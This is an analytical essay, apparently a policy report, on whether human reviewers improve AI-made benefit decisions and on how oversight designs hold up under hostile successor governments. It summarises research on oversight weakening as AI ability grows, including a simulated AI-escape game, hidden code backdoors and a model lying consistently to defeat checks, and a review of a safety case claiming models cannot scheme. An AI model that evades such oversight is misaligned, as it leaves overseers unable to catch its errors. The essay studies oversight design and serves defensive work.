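So far every wrong decision has counted equally. But missing a wrongful refusal may leave a family unable to pay its rent, while a wrongful overturn may lead only to an overpayment that the agency can recover. Let *r* be the cost of a missed error divided by the cost of a wrongful overturn. Review is then worthwhile when

*c* / *w* > (1 − *p*) / (*rp*)

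In the table, each wrongful overturn counts as one unit of harm. If a missed error does five times as much harm, the weaker reviewers should check everything again.

| | Skilled reviewers, equal costs | Weaker reviewers, equal costs | Skilled reviewers, missed error costs 5 | Weaker reviewers, missed error costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 5,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Review flagged claims | 2,635 | 4,010 | 13,035 | 19,210 |
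| Review every claim | 1,475 | 5,850 | 5,475 | 17,850 |

For the weaker reviewers, full review is better than no review when *r* is above about 1.4, and better than reviewing only flagged claims when *r* is above 3.3.

The value of *r* depends on the direction of the mistakes. If reviewers err mostly by turning correct approvals into refusals, their mistakes hurt claimants as badly as the AI's worst ones, and *r* may be less than 1. The agency could then let its weaker reviewers turn a refusal into an approval by themselves but require them to refer any approval they doubted.

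Testing reviewers cannot determine *r*, because *r* reflects a judgment about whose losses matter. A government elected to reduce benefit fraud might give overpayments more weight than its predecessor did, and therefore want a different design even with the same reviewers and AI.

### Reviewers with different aims

Political scientists use models of delegation to study when a superior should hand a decision to someone who knows more but may want something different. In the standard model, the superior wants an outcome of 0. The outcome is the chosen policy plus a random disturbance with mean 0 and variance σ². The superior's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and 0.

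If the superior decides alone, the best policy is 0 and the expected loss is σ². An agent with relevant expertise can remove a share *k* of the uncertainty, leaving (1 − *k*)σ². But the agent aims for an outcome of *b* instead of 0, which adds *b*² to the superior's loss. Delegating is better when (1 − *k*)σ² + *b*² is less than σ², which simplifies to

*b*² < *k*σ²

Suppose σ² is 100, which is also the superior's expected loss without delegation. Delegating to an agent with *k* = 0.9 and *b* = 6 reduces the loss to 46, so the superior should delegate. If the agent's expertise falls to *k* = 0.3, the loss from delegating rises to 106, and the superior should keep the decision. The superior should also keep it if *k* stays at 0.9 but *b* rises to 10, because the loss from delegating is then 110.

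Competence and loyalty can therefore partly substitute for each other. A perfectly loyal novice with *k* = 0.3 and *b* = 0 would leave a loss of 70, worse than the 46 left by the expert whose aims differ by 6. Replacing experts with loyal novices could leave a minister further from their own goals.

Greater uncertainty favours delegation if expertise keeps pace. At σ² = 200, even the agent with *k* = 0.3 and *b* = 6 is worth using, since *b*² = 36 is less than *k*σ² = 60. This supports giving a testing institute more power when a government understands AI poorly. But if AI systems advance faster than the institute's methods, *k* falls as σ² rises, and the two changes may cancel out.

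The model measures loyalty to the superior, who may not deserve it. If a new minister wants to refuse claims that the law allows, reviewers who follow the law will have a high *b* as the minister measures it. The minister then has reason to take away their powers, although claimants now need those reviewers more. A designer who wants to protect the law's aims has to measure *b* from those aims, and may also want to restrain future governments.

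Measuring *b* is harder than measuring a catch rate, although tests with matched files can reveal part of it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, hiring and lending professionals applied their own preferences with or without an AI, which suggests that such differences exist among ordinary reviewers as well as political appointees.

In *Delegating Powers* (1999), Epstein and O'Halloran report that the US Congress gave the executive less discretion when the president came from the other party, and more in fields that require technical knowledge. Both patterns are consistent with this model, but they do not show that legislators' choices produced better policy.

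Bendor and Meirowitz show in *Spatial Models of Delegation* (2004) that few of the model's usual results depend on the superior disliking risk, but many depend on the assumption that every policy is equally uncertain. That assumption often fails in AI oversight, because an agency may know quite well what happens when it leaves the AI's decisions alone and much less about what happens when reviewers change them. If the superior has a fairly predictable option, it loses less than σ² by keeping control, so an agent needs more expertise or closer aims to be worth using.

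### Discretion as a reason to learn

Giving weak reviewers stricter instructions can fail, for reasons Huber and McCarty explain in *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform* (2004). Officials in a low-capacity agency often cannot carry out an action as they intend. They gain less from trying to follow the rules if they may break them by accident anyway. A superior therefore has more trouble controlling an incompetent agency than a competent one, even if both agencies have the same aims. At the benefits agency, a detailed checklist might barely change how clerks work if they expect a reprimand whatever they do.

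Gailmard and Patty raise the main objection to cutting weak reviewers' powers. In *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), they argue that officials must spend their own time and effort to acquire expertise, and that those who care about policy, the "zealots", do so only if they will be able to use it. Those who don't care about policy, the "slackers", have no such motive. Zealots often have aims of their own, so a superior who wants experts may have to give discretion to officials whose aims differ somewhat from the superior's.

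A simplified version of the delegation model shows why. If an agent has discretion and learns, the agent reduces the uncertainty around the preferred outcome by *k*σ², which is 90 when *k* = 0.9 and σ² = 100. An agent without discretion gains nothing from learning, because someone else chooses the policy. A superior who withholds power from an untrained agent until *k* rises may therefore wait forever.

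In the benefits agency, this could justify letting weaker reviewers keep full powers for a while. A year of full review produces 1,840 more wrong decisions than review of flagged claims alone. If the reviewers recover their old skill as a result, the agency makes 2,535 fewer wrong decisions in each later year. Over three later years, the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about one in four. It is a poor bet if managers have no particular reason to think that the reviewers' problem is a lack of discretion.

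Research on AI oversight offers some support for a link between discretion and motivation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops, each with three psychologists or computer scientists. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers. They often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches that used their judgment, such as looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or making sure that borderline students got a fair grade. They also wanted to contribute meaningfully to the work. With twelve people and one short task, the workshops can't show that discretion makes reviewers more skilled, but they suggest that giving reviewers less to check need not demoralise them. People may be more motivated by reviewing 10,000 doubtful claims with real authority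 than by confirming 100,000 routine ones.

### Helping people judge an AI that knows more

An agency could try to improve reviewers' judgment instead of changing their powers. Researchers on scalable oversight look for methods that let a person or a weaker AI supervise a stronger AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested simple methods on people who knew that their AI assistant was usually but not always right.

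In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They first chose an answer alone, then questioned a language model and could change their minds. The researchers had recorded the model's own answers beforehand, and for each person three were right and one was wrong. Half the participants began by reading arguments the model wrote for both answers.

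Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%. The break-even rule helps explain the gap. Participants chose the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, a catch rate of 37.5%. Their overall score implies that they chose the wrong answer in about 103 of the 576 cases where the model was right, a wrongful-overturn rate of about 18%. The catch rate was therefore about 2.1 times the wrongful-overturn rate, but it must be more than 3 times as high for review to improve accuracy when an AI is wrong a quarter of the time. The catch rate also overstates how well participants caught errors on their own, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model argued for the correct answer during the conversation.

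Reading arguments for both answers did not significantly improve overall accuracy. It did help when the model was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis. In 40 of the 72 successful cases, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. These methods would work less well with a model whose wrong answers were consistent, whether they were mistakes or deliberate lies.

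The second study gave people internet access and more time. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time. About half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. People with the list scored 73% and people without it scored 74%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

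After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. A $15 bonus for each correct answer, offered to later participants, did not prevent this. Ten people who worked without AI also scored 73% on average, and two of them beat all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. The group is tiny, but its results suggest that an agency might gain more by finding its best reviewers than by giving all of them an assistant. The lists may also have been too weak to test the idea fairly, since experts thought only about 40% of the items would productively guide a non-expert's research.

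In a more hopeful earlier study, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a correct answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. A repeat of the experiment showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

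Long conversations may also be a sign of hard questions, so the pattern does not prove that people used this strategy. It was also absent from the reading-comprehension questions. But if Recchia and colleagues are right, the people succeeded because they knew things the model did not, and this advantage will shrink as models learn more. They summarise a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments, which fits this explanation. Teams of people and AI generally did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

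Reviewers are most likely to be useful where they have information the AI lacks. For example, a benefits agency could let them phone claimants or examine original documents, instead of asking them to reread the file the AI has already processed.

### How success falls as the gap grows

The gap in ability between reviewers and the AI may matter more than the reviewers' ability alone. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this gap with language models playing four games. In each game, a guard tries to detect or stop an opponent. The researchers rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a guard with rating *G* beats an opponent with rating *H* with probability

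1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. Because general ability helps more in some games than in others, Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings for general ability and for each role in each game. They then estimated how often guards would succeed against opponents whose general ability was 400 points higher:

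| Game | Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the player with a hidden identity | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct side of an argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would get 50% in the debate game, so the apparent success there is almost worthless. The estimates also assume the best available chain of supervision, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. Every link must succeed, so two links that each succeed 80% of the time succeed together only 64% of the time. Success generally falls further as the gap between the trusted model and the strongest one widens.

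Ability affected the debate and coding games differently, which matters for designing oversight. More capable judges did better in debates, while more capable debaters did not fool judges more often. In the coding game, ability helped attackers more than guards, but mainly because stronger attackers were better at writing flaws that worked. Their working flaws were no harder to detect than those of weaker attackers. Recchia and colleagues add that the debate questions did not get harder as the judges got stronger, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers.

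No people took part in these games, and the researchers instructed the models to behave as opponents, so the percentages are a poor forecast of how any real team of reviewers would perform. They are still a reason for an institute that tests AI systems to choose powers that don't depend on outwitting the system. For example, the institute could require developers to limit what a model can access, or withhold approval until developers provide evidence the institute can check.

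### Debate when judges already have an opinion

In the debate method, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer researchers have assigned it.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate and consultancy with judges who had strong beliefs. The judges, 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, assessed factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

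The advantage was clearest for people with mainstream views, who reached 71.1% with debate and 55.9% with consultancy. Sceptics reached 69.0% with debate and 64.3% with consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. A single persuasive adviser was especially harmful when it argued against judges who had started with the right answer. In those 140 sessions, only 49.3% of the judges kept that answer.

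*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and questions about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. The experiments included 507 people in total, about half of whom began with a false general belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%.

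The improvement is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing. The reported percentages imply 92 judges in the debate condition, so the 95% interval for their final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%. These judges also started ten points below the consultancy group, so they had more room to improve.

A more basic problem with using these results to design an agency is that researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, making it much less reliable than most AI systems in use. If an agency's AI is right 95% of the time, accepting everything it says already gives 95% accuracy, and debate has to beat that. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using a method like debate outperformed those who consulted a modern leading model that had chosen its own answer. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, five commercial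 models serving as judges answered between 85% and 93% of the questions correctly before reading any debate, when they had not been told to hold a particular belief. Debate could still be valuable where people have reason to fear that the AI is trying to mislead them, since accepting its answers would then be dangerous however accurate it is elsewhere.

Debate helped AI judges less consistently than it helped people. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. An agency that replaced tired reviewers with a cheap AI judge could therefore make oversight worse. Carro and colleagues also cite newer work by Elasky and colleagues (2026), who found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at classifying the answers. They also cite Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained debaters with a weaker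 AI as judge. This improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Combining several judges looks more promising. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's separate judgments and weighted each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further. Requiring identical AI judges to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, and judges in a minority were more likely to abandon a correct answer than to adopt one. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in more varied panels of seven AI judges, drawn at random from five models.

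The benefits agency could use voting to limit the harm from its weaker reviewers. If three of them checked every claim separately and the majority decided, they would catch 35% of the AI's errors, compared with 40% for a single reviewer. But they would wrongly overturn only 0.26% of its correct decisions, compared with 3%, leaving 3,491 wrong decisions in total. This requires three times the work and assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. Colleagues with the same training and managers will often make the same mistake, so the real gain would be smaller.

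Confidence could also help decide who may reverse the AI. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgments with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, however, programmers checking an AI agent's code were just as confident when they missed a defect as when they found one. An agency should therefore test whether its own reviewers' confidence predicts their accuracy before it lets confident reviewers act alone and makes the others refer their doubts.

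### Requiring proof before relying on review

All these designs assume that someone has checked whether review works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that governments usually have not. He examined 41 policies and found that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies then make faulty algorithms look acceptable. Vendors and agencies can avoid responsibility by blaming the person who was supposed to catch the error. One practical reason for failure, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), is that overseers have many cases and little time.

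Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm's role in a decision before using it, and to show empirical evidence for any human oversight it proposes. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. If the agency could not show that its reviewers catch errors, it could not use their presence as a reason to adopt the system.

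The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, makes a similar demand but is more hopeful about people. It notes that child welfare experts in Britain have corrected bad algorithmic advice. It proposes randomised trials for each high-risk use to find out whether people can follow an AI's good advice and reject its bad advice. It also argues that if a system has biases that oversight can't prevent, nobody should use it in that form.

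One objection to both proposals is that regulators don't yet know how to judge such proof. Gaube and colleagues note that it is hard to turn the legal requirements into measurable criteria, and standard evaluation methods may not capture how people, software and workplaces affect one another. This objection is stronger against requiring proof for every use than against requiring it for benefit claims, where staff can often establish the right answer.

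Another reply is that the break-even rule compares review only with no review, but an agency that failed the proof and had to give up its AI would return to decisions by staff alone. If staff get 8% of claims wrong, the agency would make 8,000 mistakes a year, more than the AI makes with the weaker reviewers. If they get 3% wrong, it would make 3,000, and claimants would be better off without the AI. A fair trial therefore has to include staff working alone as well as the AI with and without review, so that the agency holds both systems to the same standard.

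People may also value human review for reasons other than accuracy. A claimant may want a person to listen and explain the decision, even if this doesn't change the result. That is a good reason to offer a conversation or an appeal, but a weak reason to give the power to overturn decisions to reviewers who make them worse.

The demand for proof applies to AI developers as well. Google DeepMind has made a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for the claim that its models cannot scheme, or secretly work against their developers. The case relies on human oversight of AI systems inside the company being at least as strong and effective as oversight of employees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects, among other things, that DeepMind describes this oversight only in abstract terms and that its effectiveness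 is "asserted, not demonstrated". Ordinary oversight of people has also failed badly, as at the bank Société Générale and the trading firm Knight Capital.

Part of the same objection is that oversight may change over time, partly because the pursuit of productivity encourages companies to weaken it. Green's proposal has the same problem if the agency provides its evidence only before adoption. Reviewers with a ratio of 50 could honestly pass a trial when the AI was wrong 5% of the time, then start doing more harm than good after an update reduced its error rate to 1%.

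## Testing a design against a change of government

A trial shows how well reviewers work under the managers who run it, but not what a new government would do with the same reviewers, rules and records. Political scientists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly by asking how politicians who expect to lose power can protect their policies. Their usual answer is to write detailed procedures into law. A newer argument is that when an agency relies on AI, detailed procedures can also help a successor who wants to abuse them.

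### Procedures that bind successors

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argue in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989) that legislators use procedures to hold an agency to the bargain behind a law without watching it constantly. In 1977, for example, the US Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep a fuller written record when it made air-pollution rules, and to state its intentions and reasons more clearly. Procedures can also make it easy for the people a law is meant to benefit to notice when the agency departs from it and complain to legislators, a mechanism political scientists call a "fire alarm".

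Legislators can't rely on correcting the agency afterwards, because each departure changes the starting point for the next bargain. Suppose a law needs the agreement of two chambers and a president. The lower chamber wants reviewers to check 20% of benefit refusals, the upper chamber wants 50% and the president wants 80%. They settle on 50%. If the agency then checks only 30%, the lower chamber prefers this to the original bargain and blocks any correction. If the agency checks 10%, all three want a higher figure, but they still can't return to 50%, because the lower chamber will accept nothing above 30%, which is as far from its ideal as 10% is.

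This theory predicts that legislators will impose procedures in advance when they fear an agency will drift. The history of US air-pollution law fits the prediction, but McCubbins and colleagues present it as an illustration, not a test.

The political scientist Terry Moe added that the politicians behind a law must also fear their opponents, who may one day run the agency. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (De Figueiredo, 2001) summarises the protections Moe calls insulation, such as detailed mandates, professional staff, limits on political oversight and a larger role for the courts. These protections make an agency clumsier, so its creators would never choose them on technical grounds alone. Moe's theory therefore predicts that political uncertainty produces insulated and inefficient agencies. One of his cases is the US workplace-safety regulator. According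 to adambrown.info's *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, reading notes on Moe's 1989 essay, labour groups responded to political uncertainty by burdening the agency with awkward mechanisms to force it to act.

Insulation works better under some constitutions than others. A detailed statute gives much more protection in the United States, where several bodies can block a repeal, than in a parliamentary system, where a new majority can usually repeal the statute.

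### When insulation pays

De Figueiredo turned Moe's theory into a game between two parties, A and B. Party A wins each election with probability γ. The winner runs its own programme and decides whether to scrap its rival's. A programme that runs alone is worth 1 per term to its own party and nothing to the other. If both run, each party gets β, which is less than 1. Each term counts *d* times as much as the one before, where *d* is less than 1. If one party scraps its rival's programme, the rival does the same at every later opportunity.

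If both parties show restraint, A's total payoff is β / (1 − *d*). If A scraps B's programme, A gets 1 now and an average of γ in each later term, for a total of 1 + *d*γ / (1 − *d*). Restraint is therefore at least as good for A when

β ≥ 1 − *d* + *d*γ

The same reasoning for B gives β ≥ 1 − *d*γ. With *d* = 0.9, evenly matched parties will leave each other's programmes alone if β is at least 0.55. If A wins 80% of elections, β has to be at least 0.82, because A has little to fear from retaliation. Uncertain elections therefore make restraint easier, the opposite of what Moe's account suggests.

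In a second version, a party can insulate its programme when it first takes office. The programme then survives every change of government but is worth only a fraction α of what it was. Suppose *d* is 0.9, β is 0.6, and the rival neither insulates its own programme nor shows restraint. A party that wins one election in five gains from insulation even if the programme loses 60% of its value, whereas a party that wins four in five gains only if the loss is below about 12%. De Figueiredo therefore predicts that weak parties insulate most, while dominant ones prefer agencies that work well.

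De Figueiredo objects that Moe chose cases that suited his theory, since environmental and consumer groups rarely held power. When Congress created a radio regulator in 1927, American broadcasters had little to fear from future opponents, and the law gave the regulator wide discretion, limited mainly by a duty to serve the public interest. But the Democrats had seen Republicans reverse their tariff cuts for decades, and in 1934 they made their new cuts harder to undo by moving power over tariffs from Congress to the president. These cases, too, only illustrate the theory, because de Figueiredo did not compare a large sample of agencies.

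Insulating an agency from political control does not guarantee that it will survive. More than half of the agencies that the US government created from 1946 onwards and listed in its official manual had ended by 1997, and political turnover was one of the main causes. This count does not show whether insulated agencies lasted longer than others.

### How a successor could learn to pass review

Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, argues that tight procedures can make abuse easier as well as harder. A language model's judgment of a case is uncertain, so an agency that must defend its decisions in court adds fixed thresholds, standard reasons and records. This creates a stable boundary, which Peterson calls the "alignment surface", between actions that pass review and actions that trigger a flag. A later government can submit an action, see whether it passes, revise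 it and try again.

Peterson gives the example of a government that wants to turn a regulator against its opponents. In a traditional agency, the government would have to persuade many officials to read the rules selectively and give consistent reasons, and any of them might refuse or talk to the press. If a language model reviews submissions instead, a few loyal officials can revise each one until it passes, and the model can write plausible justifications for thousands of cases.

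The model has three main variables:

- Scale, *x*, is the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review.
- Codification, *s*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how standardised and repeatable the review is.
- Safeguards, *r*, are limits on how many versions of an action officials can try, separation between the people who evaluate actions and those who carry them out, and fast ways to challenge and reverse a decision. This *r* has nothing to do with the cost ratio in the break-even rule.

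Legislators and agencies first set the safeguards, which are slow to change because they often need new laws, independent staff and secure funding. Institutions then choose the scale and codification under pressure to save money or reduce delays. They weigh the benefits against running costs and the chance that an abusive government will inherit the system. Finally, a successor government takes over, which is autocratic with probability δ and otherwise democratic.

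An agency that uses AI on more cases tends to rely more on fixed rules, because its staff can examine only a limited number of borderline cases. Suppose the invented benefits agency has time to check 10,000 of its 100,000 claims by hand. If the AI handles 20,000 claims, staff can check half of them. If it handles 80,000, they can check only one in eight, and fixed rules have to settle the rest.

### The probability of failure

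Peterson defines failure as a state in which courts and other oversight bodies can no longer reliably stop or undo what the government does, even if elections continue. An autocratic government can cause failure in two ways. The first is open abuse, which consists of clearly forbidden acts that succeed because enforcement is imperfect. Its probability of success is *F*₀. The second is abuse that passes review, which consists of legally doubtful acts that clear the agency's procedures and gradually weaken the limits on power.

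The second kind depends on repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding an action that passes, does serious harm and lasts long enough to matter. If a government makes 20 attempts at each of 10 decision points, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. With 50 decision points, the chance rises to 63%.

Peterson summarises this search in a single number, the intensity μ:

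μ = μ₀ + η*xs*

Here μ₀ is the risk that would exist without a standardised AI system, and η measures how much the system adds. Better safeguards reduce both. The probability that some abuse passes review and succeeds is 1 − *e*^(−μ). If the two kinds of abuse succeed independently, the total probability of failure under an autocratic government is

*F* = 1 − (1 − *F*₀)*e*^(−μ)

A designer can use the model to ask how widely an agency may use AI before the risk from abuse that passes review reaches some limit, p̄. Setting 1 − *e*^(−μ) equal to p̄ gives μ = −ln(1 − p̄). Replacing μ with μ₀ + η*xs* and solving for *x* gives the critical scale:

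*x* = (−ln(1 − p̄) − μ₀) / (η*s*)

With the invented values p̄ = 0.2, μ₀ = 0.05 and η = 0.5, the critical scale is about 0.58 when *s* is 0.6, so the agency could send about 58% of its decisions through the system before the risk reached 20%. If *s* rises to 0.9, the critical scale falls to 0.38. If better safeguards then halve η, it rises to 0.77. An agency could therefore use AI more widely than before, even with stricter codification, if it strengthened its safeguards first. But if μ₀ is above about 0.22, the risk exceeds 20% however little the agency uses AI.

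### When more codification does harm

Codification reduces open abuse because written rules and records expose clear violations. Peterson assumes that this benefit shrinks as codification increases, since the early rules stop the most blatant acts. Meanwhile, each increase makes it easier to learn what will pass. More codification raises the total risk when

(1 − *F*₀)η*x* > −*F*₀′

where −*F*₀′ is the rate at which further codification reduces open abuse.

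For example, suppose the probability of successful open abuse is 0.3*e*^(−3*s*), μ₀ and η stay at 0.05 and 0.5, and 80% of decisions go through the system. These values are also invented.

| Codification | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse passes review and succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 5% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 12% | 16% | 26% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 25% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 34% | 35% |

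Total risk is lowest when codification is about 0.31. If only 20% of decisions go through the system, risk is lowest at about 0.74, so a system that handles a small share of decisions can benefit from much stricter rules than one that handles a large share.

Codification combines auditability and standardisation, which have opposite effects in the model. Greater auditability reduces open abuse because overseers can more easily trace and challenge what officials did. Greater standardisation makes the pass mark more stable and reusable, which helps insiders learn what will pass. If the agency in the table had auditability of 0.9 but standardisation of only 0.3, the total risk would be 17% instead of 35%.

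An agency can separate the two to some extent. It can log every decision in detail while leaving a wide band of borderline scores for people to judge, which makes the result of each attempt less predictable. This takes staff, which an agency that adopted AI to reduce staffing may not have.

### Why a temporary push for efficiency can last

Suppose the benefits agency sends 30% of its decisions through the system with codification of 0.5. The risk from abuse that passes review is then 12%. Claims surge during a recession, and the agency expands the system to 80% of decisions with codification of 0.9. The risk rises to 34%, even though no safeguard has weakened, because the agency did not expand the safeguards along with the system.

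When the recession ends, a democratic government may want to repair the damage. Peterson assumes that it keeps the larger system and its audit records and tries only to make the rules less standardised. At a scale of 0.8, it would have to reduce standardisation from 0.9 to 0.43 to bring the risk back to 20%. Stopping at 0.6 would leave the risk at 25%. Each further reduction is at least as hard as the one before, and reductions are harder in a large system because more offices depend on the same rules.

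That government can reasonably stop early, since the remaining repairs may cost more than it expects to gain from them. This result depends on Peterson's assumptions about these costs. If software lowered the cost of separating the rules used by different offices, the government might complete the repair.

### Design advice and signs to look for

Peterson recommends judging a reform by what insiders can learn from it as well as by what overseers can see. To make repeated attempts less useful, agencies can limit how many versions of an action officials submit, keep the results of test submissions from the people who carry out policy, and reverse harmful decisions quickly. Measures that target only open abuse help less once abuse that passes review has become likely, because a government can then get what it wants without openly breaking the rules.

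The danger is probably greatest where AI review decides important matters, gives detailed feedback, and uses the same criteria in many offices. It is probably smaller where the AI only advises, or where an independent body does the reviewing.

The model also leads to three predictions that researchers could test:

- After a change of government, actions that pass official review but provoke public challenges should be more common in agencies with larger and more standardised AI systems.
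- This difference should be greatest where insiders get quick feedback and the same people evaluate and carry out actions.
- After a crisis, agencies should keep their audit records but reverse only part of the standardisation, especially where the system is large.

Internal records might also show officials rewording the same proposal until it passes, or dividing it into smaller steps. To test the first prediction, researchers could compare agencies with one another before and after the same new government took office. A controversial government will face more challenges whether or not it uses AI, so counting disputes would not be enough. Agencies also don't adopt AI at random, so those with the largest systems may already handle the most disputed decisions.

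### How far to trust the model

Peterson does not estimate μ₀, η or any other parameter from data, so a designer cannot use the critical scale as a legal limit. The direction of the main results follows from assumptions. In the model, codification increases the abuse that passes review because Peterson assumes that stable feedback makes each attempt more likely to succeed. Peterson uses the model to work out what this assumption implies when scale is growing and safeguards are slow.

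Clearer rules may also leave fewer doubtful cases to exploit. Peterson allows for this in an appendix by multiplying η*xs* by ω, the share of doubtful cases that remain exploitable. Suppose ω falls from 0.52 to 0.28 as codification rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The product of *s* and ω then falls from 0.31 to 0.25, so more codification reduces both kinds of abuse. Peterson plausibly expects doubtful cases to decline more slowly where people disagree about values or the constitution. Much of a benefits agency's work concerns income, rent and household size, where clear rules may settle most questions.

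The formula also treats decision points as independent. If agencies share software, a trick that works in one may work in all of them, and Peterson concludes that the real danger may be greater than the model implies. But the agencies would also share the software's defences, so the chance of finding any successful trick could be lower than the formula gives, while the damage from finding one would be much greater.

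Finally, the model has only democratic and autocratic successors. A minister who won an election on a promise of stricter benefit rules is not an autocrat, and an oversight design that stopped every such change would prevent voters, as well as ministers, from changing policy.

### The case for tight procedures

Loose procedures may leave even more room for abuse. If no written standard says when reviewers may uphold a refusal, a new minister doesn't need to work out where the limit is and can tell staff to refuse more claims. Claimants will find it hard to prove that anyone broke a rule, and courts will find it hard to rule that anyone did. The fire alarms that McCubbins and colleagues describe work only if people outside the agency can tell when it has departed from the law.

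Peterson accepts that codification is protective at first, but his formula may still understate the harm of loosening it, because μ₀ does not depend on codification. In the example with 80% of decisions in the system, reducing *s* from 0.9 to 0.3 lowers μ from 0.41 to 0.17. But if looser rules also let officials justify almost anything, and μ₀ rose from 0.05 to 0.30, μ would be 0.42. The agency would have gained nothing, and open abuse would be more likely.

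Loose procedures also depend on officials willing to resist. Peterson notes that people can refuse orders or leak documents, which is less of an obstacle for a government that uses an AI system. This resistance does offer protection, but it is inconsistent, and a government can replace the people who resist. Designers therefore have good reason to keep strict rules and full records for questions with clear answers. Peterson's argument is stronger for decisions that depend on contested judgment, though there it supports limiting access to feedback more than keeping rules vague.

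### What applies to AI developers

Peterson's model concerns AI that officials use inside government, but repeated attempts are also a problem for institutes that test AI models. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing a fixed safety test. A developer that submits it 20 times, adjusting it between attempts, has a 64% chance of at least one pass if the attempts are independent, and probably a higher chance if it learns from each result. An institute can limit resubmissions, keep some tests secret and withhold detailed feedback. Here the developer exploits the boundary, and it can do so under any government.

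The political part of the argument applies less well. A benefits agency makes thousands of similar decisions, while an institute may assess only a few models a year, so a government has far fewer opportunities to search for an abuse that passes. It also has simpler options, such as replacing the institute's director or ignoring its reports. But if the institute had legal power to approve models, which METR lacks, a government might look for formally valid reasons to delay a company that had criticised it.

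### Questions about a successor

A designer can ask experienced officials to plan how a hostile successor government would use existing legal powers. For each plan, they should record who would notice and how long it would take to reverse the damage.

The successor could weaken oversight by neglect: leaving posts empty, freezing the budget while claims rise, or letting the planted test cases go out of date. If four of ten reviewers leave and nobody replaces them, each of the other six has two-thirds more claims to check. If the AI's decision to end a payment takes effect even when no reviewer has checked it, the shortage removes the safeguard. But if payments continue until a reviewer confirms the decision, a government that wants to cut spending has a reason to hire reviewers.

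Designers should check how few people a new government would have to replace to control every disputed decision. A small skilled team that settles all referred claims can reduce errors at low cost, but the government would only have to replace a handful of people. Spreading the same power across many offices would make this harder, but might lead to more mistakes. Designers should also check whether a new manager could choose which reviewer gets which claim, since the manager could then send disputed refusals to whoever is most likely to uphold them.

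The designer should then list everything a minister can change by instruction, without a new law. The list may include daily quotas, the AI's pass mark and the definition of a doubtful claim. If the minister tells staff to flag 2,000 claims a year instead of 10,000, reviewers who check only flagged claims keep all their formal powers but never see most of the AI's errors. The designer should also ask whether claimants, courts or legislators would learn of the instruction before it took effect.

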